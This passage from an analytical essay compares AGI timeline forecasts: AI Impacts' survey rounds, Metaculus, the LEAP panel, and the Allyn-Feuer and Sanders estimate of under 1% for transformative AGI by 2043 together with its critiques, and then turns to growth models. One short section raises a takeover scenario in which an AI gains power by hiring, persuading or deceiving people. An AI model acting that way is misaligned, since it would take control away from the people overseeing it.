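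This explanation fits the earlier dates badly. The HLMI forecast was 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, so it was probably near 30% by 2037, when the FAOL forecast was only 10%. For disruption alone to turn 30% into 10%, researchers would have had to expect a two-in-three chance that science would halt within 14 years, and it is hard to believe that many of them did.

The word "occupations" may also have made people think of manual work when "tasks" did not, but that can't explain a date of 2116 if wiring a house is at all typical of skilled manual work. AI Impacts also asked about 39 specific tasks, and researchers gave a 50% chance that it would be feasible for AI to install the electrical wiring in a new home by 2040.

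The answers about mathematics suggest that respondents did not take "every task" literally. The survey's 50% date for AI solving a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was 27 years away, while its date for HLMI was 24 years away, so one task had a later date than all tasks together. (If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced in November 2026 stands, AI solved such a problem three years after the survey, though with a mathematician's help.) Respondents may have taken "every task" to mean a very capable machine, without thinking about which task would be hardest for it.

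The FAOL group did have to consider the hardest case. Before giving a date for all occupations, they estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The most common answers were in computing and mathematics, the category that includes their own work, followed by science, health care and management. They may well have then used the date for the job they named as their date for all occupations. This seems the most plausible of the explanations, and it would also be the most reasonable way to answer, since full automation isn't complete until the last occupation is automated.

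Some of the FAOL group may also have overlooked the instruction to ignore adoption. Sarma and colleagues make this mistake in their RAND report, where they write that the FAOL estimate requires "not just capability but also economic deployment". The researchers who checked that report missed the mistake, so someone filling in a long questionnaire could easily make it too.

Because people were assigned to the groups at random, the groups differed only by chance, apart from who chose to finish, so something about the questions must have caused nearly all of the gap. We can't tell which part, because the FAOL group had a different definition, different instructions and different preceding questions. To separate these effects, AI Impacts would have to give some people the HLMI question after the questions about occupations, and others the FAOL question without them.

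### Four rounds of the same survey

The gap has appeared in every round. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 researchers surveyed in 2016 put the 50% date for FAOL 122 years away. The fourth round took place in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives that round's 50% dates as 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL.

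| Round | HLMI, 50% date | FAOL, 50% date | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The gap in years between HLMI and FAOL is now shrinking, but only because both milestones have come closer. FAOL was about four times as far from the survey date as HLMI in both 2023 and 2024.

Respondents weren't randomly assigned to survey rounds, so a change in the dates could come from a change in who replied. AI Impacts surveyed researchers from two conferences in 2022 and from six venues in 2023. Grace and colleagues found that people from the original two conferences had much the same views as the other respondents in 2023. The 13-year drop in the HLMI date that year therefore probably reflects a real change in researchers' views, after a year in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared. A 2019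 survey by Zhang and colleagues is harder to compare because it used an altered definition of HLMI, as AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes.

The newest round has weaknesses too. Portfolio reports a response rate of 10%, with 1,580 people left in the analysis after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, since those companies publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts used to build its list. The answers were published 21 months after they were collected, so they don't reflect any model released in 2025 or 2026.

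### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also tested a subtler change of wording while keeping the definition of HLMI the same. It asked a random half of the respondents for the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. It asked the other half for the chance that HLMI would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. The two versions are logically equivalent, since the answers to both are points on the same probability curve.

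People who named years put the 50% date 17 years away, in 2040, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057. Grace and colleagues had seen the same pattern in earlier rounds. They do not know which version is more accurate, so their published date of 2047 gives the two equal weight.

This gap suggests that many researchers have no settled date in mind and work one out from the numbers in the question. Neither the difference between a task and an occupation nor a forgotten instruction about adoption can explain it. Grace and colleagues cite an even more extreme case from a related 2023 study by Karger and colleagues. College graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether they had first seen examples of the odds of unlikely events.

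### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter and revise forecasts. In its July 2026 list of AGI questions, forecasters expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. Each question requires a single system to meet four main criteria, and neither question mentions jobs or wages.

| | "Weakly general AI" | "First general AI system" |
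|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass as human in a typed conversation | Pass as human for two hours, with images and audio as well as text, while judges try to catch it out |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | 90% on average, and at least 75% in every subject, in a large multiple-choice exam |
| Technical skill | Beat three-quarters of students in the SAT mathematics section, having trained on fewer than ten such exams | Solve 90% of programming problems of the kind used in job interviews |
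| Action | Explore every room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions |

Forecasters gave one date for each question as a whole, so nobody can say exactly how much of the four-year gap comes from each row. The exam and the programming problems probably add very little, because leading models were already solving research-level mathematics problems in 2026, and those are far harder. Most of the gap probably comes from the long conversation with hostile judges and, above all, the model car, which needs a robot with good hands. The later date is mostly a forecast of when AI will manage the last task on the list, much as the date of full automation depends on the last occupation to be automated.

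The easier question may also stay open for a reason other than ability. A model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than ten SAT papers, so it could get full marks and still not count. The question could close only if somebody built a system specially for it or interpreted the rule generously.

According to Sarma and colleagues, forecasts on questions like these have shortened from 50 years to about five years from 2025, even where the criteria include robotics. In July 2026, the forecast date for the harder question was still a little over six years away, so it has not kept getting closer at nearly that rate.

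About 1,800 people had forecast the easier question and 1,900 the harder one. Forecasters chose which question to answer, so the gap between the two dates is weaker evidence about wording than the gap between HLMI and FAOL. Still, the different criteria alone could easily explain a gap of only four years.

### A date that depends on a condition

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. Its panelists include AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting events. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers answers from April and May 2026, the median expert expects AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

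The institute's definition requires a commercially available system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. But the system may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A machine that did the non-physical part of the pharmacist's job for 300 dollars an hour would meet the price condition, though no hospital would replace her with it. The definition therefore includes some systems that are closer to expensive superhuman AGI than to transformative AGI.

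A footnote in the same article gives another definition, under which a system must beat "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, regardless of price. The main text presents the longer definition as the one in the question, so the panelists probably had that one in mind when they chose 2050.

The dates are also conditional on AGI existing before 2100. The institute first asked how likely that was, and the median answer was 80% in both groups. It then asked when AGI would arrive if it did so before 2100. This leaves out every future in which AGI comes later or never, so the dates are earlier than unconditional answers would be.

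The formula for conditional probability shows by roughly how much. Given the condition, the experts' median forecasts were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each by 80% gives:

Chance by 2039 = 0.80 × 0.25 = 20%

Chance by 2050 = 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%

Chance by 2065 = 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%

The unconditional 50% date is around 2057, about halfway between 2050 and 2065. This is approximate, because the median of several people's combined answers need not equal the product of the medians. Still, quoting "AGI by 2050" as the experts' even-odds date overstates how confident they were.

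The HLMI dates have no such condition. When a researcher answered "never", AI Impacts recorded the answer as 100 million years, so people who doubted that HLMI would ever come still lowered the average curve. On this point, 2042 should be compared with about 2057, not 2050.

The institute asked whether more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that AGI existed, not whether it actually existed. This gives the question a clear way to resolve, but it makes the date depend on how readily the panelists would agree. Jensen Huang and Gary Marcus looked at the same model in September 2026 and came to opposite conclusions, so a panel could easily take years to form a majority.

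In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panelists what percentage of the panel would describe AI progress as slow, moderate or rapid at the end of 2030. It reported the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as a 23% chance of rapid progress. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), pointed out that these are different things. If every panelist were certain that 23 out of 100 colleagues would choose "rapid", the average answer would be 23%, but no panelist would think a majority could choose it. The institute revised its report, according to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP*. The 2026 question avoids this error by asking for the probability of a majority.

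LEAP also asked its experts how much AI will have affected the world by 2040, using the statistician Nate Silver's scale for ranking technologies by importance. On average, they gave a 24% chance that AI would rank with agriculture and an 11% chance that it would rank with the rise of humans. The combined chance of a change at least as large as agriculture is therefore 35%, compared with about 20% for agreed AGI by 2039. The 35% is a mean and the 20% comes from medians, so the difference between them is only a rough guide. But the answers suggest that some experts expect transformative AI, in Karnofsky's sense, before any system meets the institute's definition of AGI.

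### The same question, different people

Groups also disagree when the wording is the same. LEAP asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster thought this would happen by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. All three groups answered the same question, which had no condition about price, so most of the nine-year spread must come from differences in what people know or expect.

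*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), which the AI company Anthropic published in October 2026, reports an even larger difference. In its survey, 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The staff see new models before anyone else, but they also chose to work at a company that expects rapid progress, and they benefit if others expect it too. The survey can't show how much each of these factors affected their answers.

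Over half of the staff also expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030, while only 5% of American workers expected this of their own work. The wording was identical, but "your work" might mean programming to one person and nursing to another, so some of the gap would remain even if both groups had the same opinion of AI.

The American answers also depend heavily on the milestone. Nearly four in ten adults expected a machine capable of a great discovery by 2030, but only one worker in 20 expected a machine that could do most of their own job. These answers are consistent, because a machine could make a great discovery by producing one brilliant result, at almost any price, without being able to do the many ordinary tasks of a job reliably every day.

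In the AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. That difference is smaller than the 17-year gap between answers that named a year and answers that gave a probability, and far smaller than the 69-year gap between forecasts for HLMI and FAOL. For AI researchers at least, the choice of question has affected the forecast more than where they took their first degree.

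Surveys with looser definitions of AGI tend to give earlier dates, but they usually differ in other ways too. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, defining AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, 22.3% thought it already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, which puts the median answer at three to five years. This definition sets no limit on cost and does not require the system to do every task, which would make the date earlier, but the poll also took place almost two years after AI Impacts' latest round and reached far fewer people. Other forecasters choose a single occupation. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead,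 2026), for example, uses an "Automated Coder", an AI that a leading AI company would rather keep than its human programmers.

In the table below, respondents were randomly assigned to one question or the other only for the HLMI and FAOL rows in each year, 2023 and 2024, so we can attribute the gap to the questions only within those two pairs. LEAP's row on eight-hour tasks gives three groups' answers to the same question, and its two rows on AGI give two groups' answers for the same definition. The HLMI and FAOL dates also moved between 2023 and 2024, although the definitions stayed the same. Most other comparisons in the table mix differences in the definition, the people and the date of the survey, and nobody can work out how much each contributes.

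| Definition | Who answered | When | Median or 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply than people | 1,714 AI researchers | October 2023 | 2047 |
| FAOL: every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | 774 AI researchers from the same survey | October 2023 | 2116 |
| HLMI | AI researchers | December 2024 | 2042 |
| FAOL | AI researchers | December 2024 | 2098 |
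| Metaculus, "weakly general AI": four tests, no robotics | About 1,800 forecasters | July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system": four harder tests, including robotics | About 1,900 forecasters | July 2026 | October 2032 |
| LEAP: better than 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work, at up to five times the cost | AI experts | April–May 2026 | 2050 if it happens before 2100; around 2057 without that condition |
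| LEAP, same definition | Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 2047 if it happens before 2100 |
| LEAP: eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | Superforecasters; AI experts; the public | April–May 2026 | 2028; 2030; 2037 |
| Cybernews: a wide range of intellectual tasks, at a well-trained person's level | 103 AI researchers | October 2026 | In three to five years |

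## The argument that transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Ari Allyn-Feuer, then a director of AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, then a research engineer at OpenAI, listed ten conditions that must all hold for transformative AGI to arrive by 2043. They estimated a probability for each and multiplied the ten together to get 0.4%. The judges of Open Philanthropy's contest had given probabilities from about 10% to about 45%, so even the lowest was about 25 times as high as theirs.

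Both authors thought AGI was possible, had staked their careers on it, and expected "stunning advancements" within 20 years. Their estimate is low because the target is demanding, the deadline is close, and many conditions must be met. Most online critics objected to the list of conditions.

### A strict reading of the contest's question

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took the contest to mean that AGI must be at work on a large scale by 2043. They based this on the contest's interest in threats to human survival, which they sorted into two groups. In one, a superintelligent system does something extraordinary, such as designing a virus that kills everyone. Its hourly cost hardly matters because it only has to do this once. In the other, AI does so much ordinary work that it displaces people throughout the economy. They assumed the judges were worried about the second group, in which cost and scale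 are essential.

Their threshold of 25 dollars an hour has to cover computing, a share of training costs, and a robot body if the job needs one. They deliberately set it high, above what 90% of the world's workers earn, because they did not want to win the argument on a technicality about price. They also expected 20 years of economic growth to make 25 dollars a more common wage. For scale, they used a tenth of the world's paid work, about a trillion hours a year.

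Under this reading, a lot of extraordinary progress would not count as transformative AGI. Vehicles that drive more safely than people and take over every driving job would not be enough on their own. Neither would robots that run warehouses with almost no staff, or software that translates poetry as well as an expert. These are all cheap but uneven AGI at best. Machines as intelligent as people that advise governments and write best-selling books would not count if they needed enormous computing power, and robots that can do most human labour would not count if they cost more than low-wage workers. Even a clear trend towards cheap, capable machines would not be enough if they had not transformed the world by 2043.

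### Ten conditions and their product

Each probability in the table assumes that the conditions above it hold. The last column multiplies them as it goes.

| Condition, by 2043 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns jobs faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than 25 dollars per human-equivalent hour | 16% | 3.8% |
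| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Chip and power production expand massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not delay it past the deadline | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause such a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not | 70% | 0.47% |
| A pandemic does not | 90% | 0.42% |
| An economic depression does not | 95% | 0.40% |

The 60% for algorithms is based mainly on past forecasts and projects that fell short. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern machine learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Seven years later radiologists regularly used AI tools, but there was a worldwide shortage of radiologists. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also cite a project that had spent a decade trying to simulate a worm with only 302 nerve cells and still could not make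 it crawl or eat, though they did not expect AGI to come from brain simulation. The worm project is also weaker evidence than Hinton's forecast because a system can do useful work without imitating an animal's nervous system.

The second condition is that AGI must learn faster than people do. People learn complex jobs by acting, seeing what happens and trying again, which can take 20 or 30 years from birth. An AI chef that has to taste each soufflé before improving the next cannot bake a hundred in sequence any faster than a human chef. If AGI arrived shortly before 2043 and learned at human speed, the first AI chemists and lawyers would start work around 2073. Developers could avoid this delay by training AGI in simulations, recording huge numbers of people at work, or having many copies learn in parallel and pool their experience. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that these methods would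 work for nearly every job by 2043.

One critic replied that developers already train thousands of copies in parallel, and that ten years is enough for a person to learn most physical skills from scratch. Sanders agreed that learning speed would not be an obstacle if AGI existed in 2023, but it would be if AGI arrived in 2038, leaving only about four years to train it for everything. He struggled to imagine how an AI could become the best swimming instructor in the world by practising on thousands of children at once, but said he was open to a higher probability for this step. Raising it to 100% would bring the final estimate to 1%.

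Robots matter because so much paid work is physical. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders split the 25 dollars an hour into 15 for computing and 10 for the body, so a robot that lasts 20,000 hours could cost up to 200,000 dollars. They thought this price achievable, partly because Tesla had spoken of selling its humanoid robot for as little as 20,000 dollars. They worried more about making enough robots. If machines did a tenth of the world's work and most of those jobs needed a robot, factories would have to produce about 40 million robots a year. Anyone who thinks robots are unnecessary can set this step to 100%, which raises the overall probability to about 0.7%.

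For chips, they considered seven equally likely possibilities for the number of silicon wafers needed, from fewer than 100,000 to more than a billion. A wafer is the disc from which a factory cuts dozens of chips, and in 2022 the world made about two million wafers of the most advanced kind. They thought production of the smallest quantities was almost certain and production of the largest almost impossible. The average probability, after also allowing for power stations, was 46%.

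Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated a 38% chance that none of the five possible derailments would cause a fatal delay. War and regulation account for most of the risk. They put the chance of a severe war at 40%, mostly because of Taiwan, and the chance that such a war would delay transformative AGI past the deadline at 75%. Multiplying these gives a 30% chance that war causes a fatal delay, so the table shows a 70% chance that it doesn't. They expected AI progress to make war more likely, since a country might attack a rival before that rival could automate its economy. They also expected it to make regulation more likely, as people began to fear for their jobs.

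The model's estimate depends heavily on what the definition of AGI requires. The probability is 24% if AI only has to be able to learn almost any human job quickly, at any price. It falls to 3.8% if the AI must also be cheap but doesn't need a body, and to 2.3% if it must be able to do physical work too. These figures are rough because they exclude derailments such as war, which could also delay expensive AGI. Still, 24% is well within the judges' range and 60 times the final figure.

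### Where the 16% comes from

The third condition lowers the result most, and its probability depends on two estimates: how much computing AGI needs, and how cheap computing becomes.

For the first, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used the human brain as a yardstick, since it is the only working example of general intelligence. An earlier estimate by the researcher Ajeya Cotra started from about 10^15 synapses, the connections between brain cells, each firing about once a second. Counting one arithmetic operation per firing gives 10^15 operations a second, which Cotra raised to 10^16 to allow a margin. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raised the estimate by a factor of about 100,000, to between 10^20 and 10^21 operations a second. They took a factor of 1,000 from an experiment in which researchers needed an artificial network of about 1,000 units to imitate one brain cell. They multiplied by another 100 because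 a cell can fire about 100 times a second and, they argued, is computing even when it does not fire.

Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, could do about 10^15 useful operations a second. The cheapest rental they found was 4.76 dollars an hour, but they assumed 2.50 for enormous orders. A dollar an hour therefore bought 4 × 10^14 operations a second, and a machine equivalent to the brain would have cost:

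Low estimate: 10^20 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 250,000 dollars an hour

High estimate: 10^21 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million dollars an hour

To reach 25 dollars, the cost must fall by a factor of 10,000 (four orders of magnitude) on the low estimate and 100,000 (five orders) on the high one. Because the 25 dollars must also pay for training and robots, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the cost must fall by at least five orders of magnitude.

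They did not expect better chips to provide most of it. The computing power that a dollar buys had been growing by about 27% a year. At that rate it would be about 38 times as great after 15 years, leaving five years to manufacture the chips. They expected a 10- to 100-fold gain. Electricity was an even harder limit. At 2023 efficiency, a machine at the high estimate would use about $100,000 of electricity an hour, and 100 million such machines would need roughly as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. They concluded that if AGI became as cheap as people by 2043, it would almost certainly be because it needed far less computing than a brain.

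Nobody knew how much computation AGI would need, so "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" gave a 10% chance to each of ten possible requirements, ranging from 10^16 operations a second or fewer to 10^25 or more. It combined these with forecasts of how much more computation a dollar would buy, which were 50% for a tenfold gain, 40% for a hundredfold gain, 8% for a larger gain and 2% for no gain. The combinations that made AGI cheap enough had a total probability of 16%.

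The coarse grid affects this result. Both scales move by factors of ten, and the combinations that add up to 16% all cost about 2.50 dollars an hour or less. The next combinations, which are excluded, cost exactly 25 dollars an hour. Including them would raise this step to about 25% and the final answer to 0.6%. Excluding them is reasonable because spending 25 dollars an hour on computing leaves nothing for training or a body. But a finer grid would have included some machines that cost 5 or 10 dollars an hour.

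### What follows if inference is certain to be cheap

Suppose someone is sure that AGI would cost less than 25 dollars an hour to run. Replacing 16% with 100% gives:

0.4% ÷ 0.16 = 2.5%

The overall probability rises more than sixfold but stays low because nine other conditions remain. A reader who finds the estimate of the brain absurd still has to dispute other steps to reach the judges' range.

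The 2.5% is approximate because the other nine probabilities would not stay the same if AGI needed very little computing. That would suggest researchers had found excellent algorithms, so the 60% for algorithms should rise. The world would need fewer chips and power stations, so the 46% for building enough of them should rise too. AGI might arrive sooner, leaving less time for a war to interrupt it. But governments might be quicker to restrict AGI if it could take voters' jobs within a year. The first three effects probably outweigh the last, so 2.5% is more likely too low than too high.

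The prices companies have charged since 2023 are better evidence on this step than any estimate based on the brain. But a low price for part of a job doesn't show how much it would cost for a machine to do the whole job.

### Whether the conditions are separate hurdles

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admitted that any list of ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Ten steps at 80% each multiply to about 11%. The steps would have to average roughly 79% to 92% to reach the judges' range of 10% to 45%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls the misuse of such lists the "multiple stage fallacy", in which people divide an event into many stages, give each a modest probability and arrive at a tiny product. One commenter thought the label premature because Yudkowsky had based it on two examples, a forecast of Donald Trump's chances that proved badly wrong and an estimate about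 cryonics that nobody can check yet.

In the longest critique, the critic objected more specifically that strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Suppose a student passes a course if her total over five exams is above average. If each mark is as likely to be above average as below it, and the marks are unrelated, she has an even chance of passing. But her chance of beating the average in all five exams is 1 in 32, or about 3%. The critic thought the paper required AGI to succeed in every area, like a student who has to beat the average in every exam. Better algorithms can compensate for scarce chips, and a cleverer machine can do more with a clumsy robot body.

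Sanders replied that each probability was conditional on success in the earlier steps, and that the paper had averaged over a wide range of computing needs. This is a good answer to the objection that the paper treated related events as independent, but it doesn't fully answer the exam objection. Conditional probabilities would give the correct chance that the student beats the average five times, but she can pass without doing that.

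The objection applies to some steps much more than others. The contest's definition requires a low price, and it also requires physical work if "nearly all" valuable tasks include it. A brilliant algorithm can't make up for failing at either. Learning faster than people is less essential, because an AI that learned at human speed could still meet the deadline if it arrived early enough or if its copies shared what they learned. The paper also lets strengths offset weaknesses within a step, as when efficient software makes up for mediocre chips in the 16% estimate, but it allows less of this between steps.

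Another commenter divided the question in two, arguing that there is surely at least a 10% chance of strong pressure to build AGI, and at least a 10% chance of success if people try that hard. Even these very cautious numbers multiply to 1%, more than double the paper's result. Sanders put the first probability at 100% and replied that the paper was an attempt to estimate the second. The two-step version has too little detail to be a serious forecast, but it is a useful warning that the number of steps can influence the answer as much as the evidence does.

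### Whether the brain is a good yardstick

Critics also thought 10^20 operations a second was far too high. Software already recognised objects about as well as people on many tests, using a tiny fraction of the computing that the paper's method would assign to the parts of the brain that handle vision. Imitating a brain cell exactly is also different from doing its useful work. A synapse contains hundreds of proteins, but many may keep it alive or let it grow without contributing to the calculation.

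Driving gives a clearer test. The longest critique includes a guess that driving uses at least 1% of the brain, which would be 10^18 to 10^19 operations a second on the paper's estimate. The self-driving cars of 2023 used about 10^14. On this reasoning they should have had almost no chance of working, yet Sanders regularly rode in them around San Francisco.

Sanders called this a good argument. He said that a forecast made in 2010 by the paper's method would have ranged from 10^14 to 10^23, so the real figure would have been surprising but not shocking. He added that the cars of 2023 did not do everything a human driver's brain does, since they needed vastly more practice than a teenager and coped badly with unfamiliar cities and odd situations. The width of the range makes his defence less convincing, because evidence can hardly contradict such a wide forecast and the forecast gives little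 guidance.

He was willing to lower the estimate for the brain by one or two orders of magnitude, which he thought would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16%. If the other steps stayed the same, the final probability would be about 0.65% to 0.9%. Another commenter, who had experimented with the paper's online calculator, thought that properly accounting for uncertainty about the brain would double or triple the probability, to around 1%. The objection is strong, but these corrections alone would not bring the result close to 10%.

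Sanders also said how developments in driving would affect his view. If self-driving taxis still struggled with crowded car parks and rare situations in 2030, he would think AGI less likely. If they were common across the United States but rare elsewhere, he would not change his view. If they could quickly learn to drive in any country, with new signs and rules, he would think AGI much more likely.

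### Derailments and rescues

The last five conditions caused a different confusion. One critic pointed out that if the first five have all been met by 2043, transformative AGI already exists, so a later war cannot stop it from arriving. If they are met only just before 2043, there is hardly any time left for a war.

Sanders explained that the first five estimates give the chance of reaching transformative AGI if nothing goes badly wrong. The other five give the chance that nothing does. This makes the calculation coherent, although the paper sometimes assumes that AGI exists when it estimates the risks. For example, it argues that AGI would make engineered pandemics more likely. Sanders replied that AGI would come well before transformative AGI, so early AGI could still create such dangers.

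Sanders more readily accepted another of the critic's points, saying that the estimate for war might depend too much on where chip factories were in 2023. An invasion of Taiwan would do so much damage because factories there made 92% of the world's most advanced chips in 2019. But the fifth condition assumes that chip production has expanded enormously, and by then much of it might be outside Taiwan. Correcting this can't change the overall probability much, since removing all five derailments raises it only to 1.1%.

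The critic's next proposal can change it a great deal. If bad events can push a world off the path to AGI, good ones can push it onto the path. Governments might start a race like the one to the moon, an expensive superintelligent machine might make key scientific discoveries, or an economic boom might flood the field with money. The critic gave each a 5% chance of rescuing a world that would otherwise miss the deadline:

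Chance of at least one rescue = 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 14%

The world has a 99% chance of starting off track, so the total is also about 14%. If each rescue has only a 1% chance, the total is still about 3%.

Sanders agreed that the paper had given no explicit probability to such rescues and that adding them produced much higher numbers. This objection weakens the headline figure more than any other. For the total to stay below 1%, the combined chance of all possible rescues must be less than about 0.6%. The critic's three examples are too plausible for anyone to confidently put their combined chance that low, even though the critic's 5% was an invented figure and it is harder to rescue a world that is 30 years behind schedule than to derail one that is on schedule.

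### Whether early AGI would speed up the rest

Whether early AI could bring transformative AGI sooner depends above all on how much it can help with research. According to the longest critique, automating research and development would greatly shorten the time to AGI, even if physical work remained difficult. AI researchers might run at ten times human speed, learn in two years what takes people 20, and then work on better algorithms, chips and robots. Sanders and the critic both thought that the speed of this self-improvement was probably the biggest source of their disagreement.

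Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed for some acceleration. One of their scenarios has wafer production growing by 85% a year for 15 years, far beyond anything the industry planned. But they thought the time physical projects take would limit what even a superhuman researcher could achieve by 2043. A new chip factory takes three to five years to build. Extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method that prints the finest patterns on chips, took about 25 years to get from early research to mass production, and five other improvements they list took between 12 and 40 years. They also expected the first AGIs to arrive late in the period, leaving little time to use them.

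These delays are better evidence about factories than about research. Early AGI could search for a better chip design much faster than people, but it would still have to wait for concrete to set and for machines to finish each batch of wafers. If it found an algorithm that did the same work with a thousandth of the computing, it would need neither a better chip nor a new factory. The paper itself treats software efficiency as almost the only route to cheap AGI. The physical delays therefore offer less protection against a sudden acceleration than the paper suggests. Economists have tried to model how much automating some tasks can speed up the rest, and their results vary widely.

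The authors used the same method to estimate a 41% chance of transformative AGI by 2100. When asked about 2053, Sanders guessed 3% "without much thought". That is about seven times the 0.4% estimate for 2043, so anything that brought the whole schedule forward by a decade should raise the chance by 2043 to about 3%.

### Danger from systems below the bar

Several critics thought that transformative AGI was the wrong thing to forecast, because an AI might be able to seize power long before it met the definition. It would not need its own robots if it could get people to act for it by hiring, persuading or deceiving them.

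One commenter showed that dropping the conditions on cost and robots raises the result from 0.4% to about 4%. Also dropping the condition that chips and power expand raises it to about 9%, which is close to the lowest of the judges' probabilities. Perhaps some judges had a looser definition in mind than the one in their contest, although nothing they published about their probabilities confirms this.

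Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had partly anticipated the objection. They set aside disasters that a machine could cause with a single extraordinary act, and agreed that cost was irrelevant to those. Sanders also conceded that AGI could have great influence just by giving people instructions, but he would not call human work automated if the chief executive were an AGI and everyone else still had to go to work. His distinction is right for the contest's definition. For someone mainly concerned with human survival, the 9% is more relevant than the 0.4%, and it may still be too low because it keeps the condition that AI must learn jobs faster than people do.

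## Economic and growth models of the way from partial to full automation

Economic models can help show how much early AI would speed up the work it could not yet do. The simplest model assumes that an economy needs its tasks in fixed proportions, as a car needs four wheels and one engine.

Suppose machines learn to do half of all work, measured in hours, instantly and for nothing. The people who used to do that half move over to the other half. Twice as many people now do the remaining tasks, so the economy produces twice as much. It can't produce more than that, however fast the machines become. If machines take over a share f of the work:

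Highest possible output = 1 ÷ (1 − f) times the old output

On this calculation, automating 50% of all work multiplies output by 2, automating 90% by 10, and automating 99% by 100. Going from 90% to 99% therefore raises output tenfold, so a machine that does "most" work and one that does "nearly all" may look close together on a list of tasks but have very different effects on output.

The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that machine work is free and that people can change jobs. If no displaced worker can learn the remaining tasks, the same number of people do those tasks as before, and output doesn't rise.

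### When tasks can replace one another

Real proportions are rarely fixed. If blood tests became free while doctors stayed scarce, a hospital would order more tests and save some of its doctors' time. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. At σ = 0 the proportions are fixed. At σ = 0.5, a 10% fall in the price of one task relative to another raises its relative use by about 5%. The standard model keeps σ the same throughout the economy, hence its name, constant elasticity of substitution:

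Output = [average over all tasks of X^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

X is the amount of each task that people or machines do. If machines do a share f of the tasks in unlimited quantities, people spread themselves evenly over the rest, and σ is below 1, the ceiling becomes:

Highest possible output = [1 ÷ (1 − f)]^(1/(1 − σ)) times the old output

| Share of work that becomes free | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 or more |
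|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | No ceiling |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | No ceiling |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | No ceiling |

When 90% of work is automated, raising σ from 0 to 0.5 lifts the ceiling as much as automating another 9% of all work would with fixed proportions. Anyone who forecasts growth from the share of tasks automated is therefore also assuming something about σ, usually without saying so. Even at σ = 1, the gains take a lot of machine work. With half the tasks automated, doubling machine work raises output by only 41%.

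*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) traces the economics of self-improving AI to a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, which derived the conditions for accelerating or even explosive growth. Aghion, Jones and Jones found that when σ is below 1, essential tasks that are hard to improve hold growth back. Automated tasks become so cheap that people spend a shrinking share of their income on them, as happened with food after farming was mechanized. Continual automation can then produce growth at a constant rate. If machines took over a tenth of the remaining work every year, the ceiling in the fixed-proportions model would rise by about 11% a year.

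### Work that growth can do without

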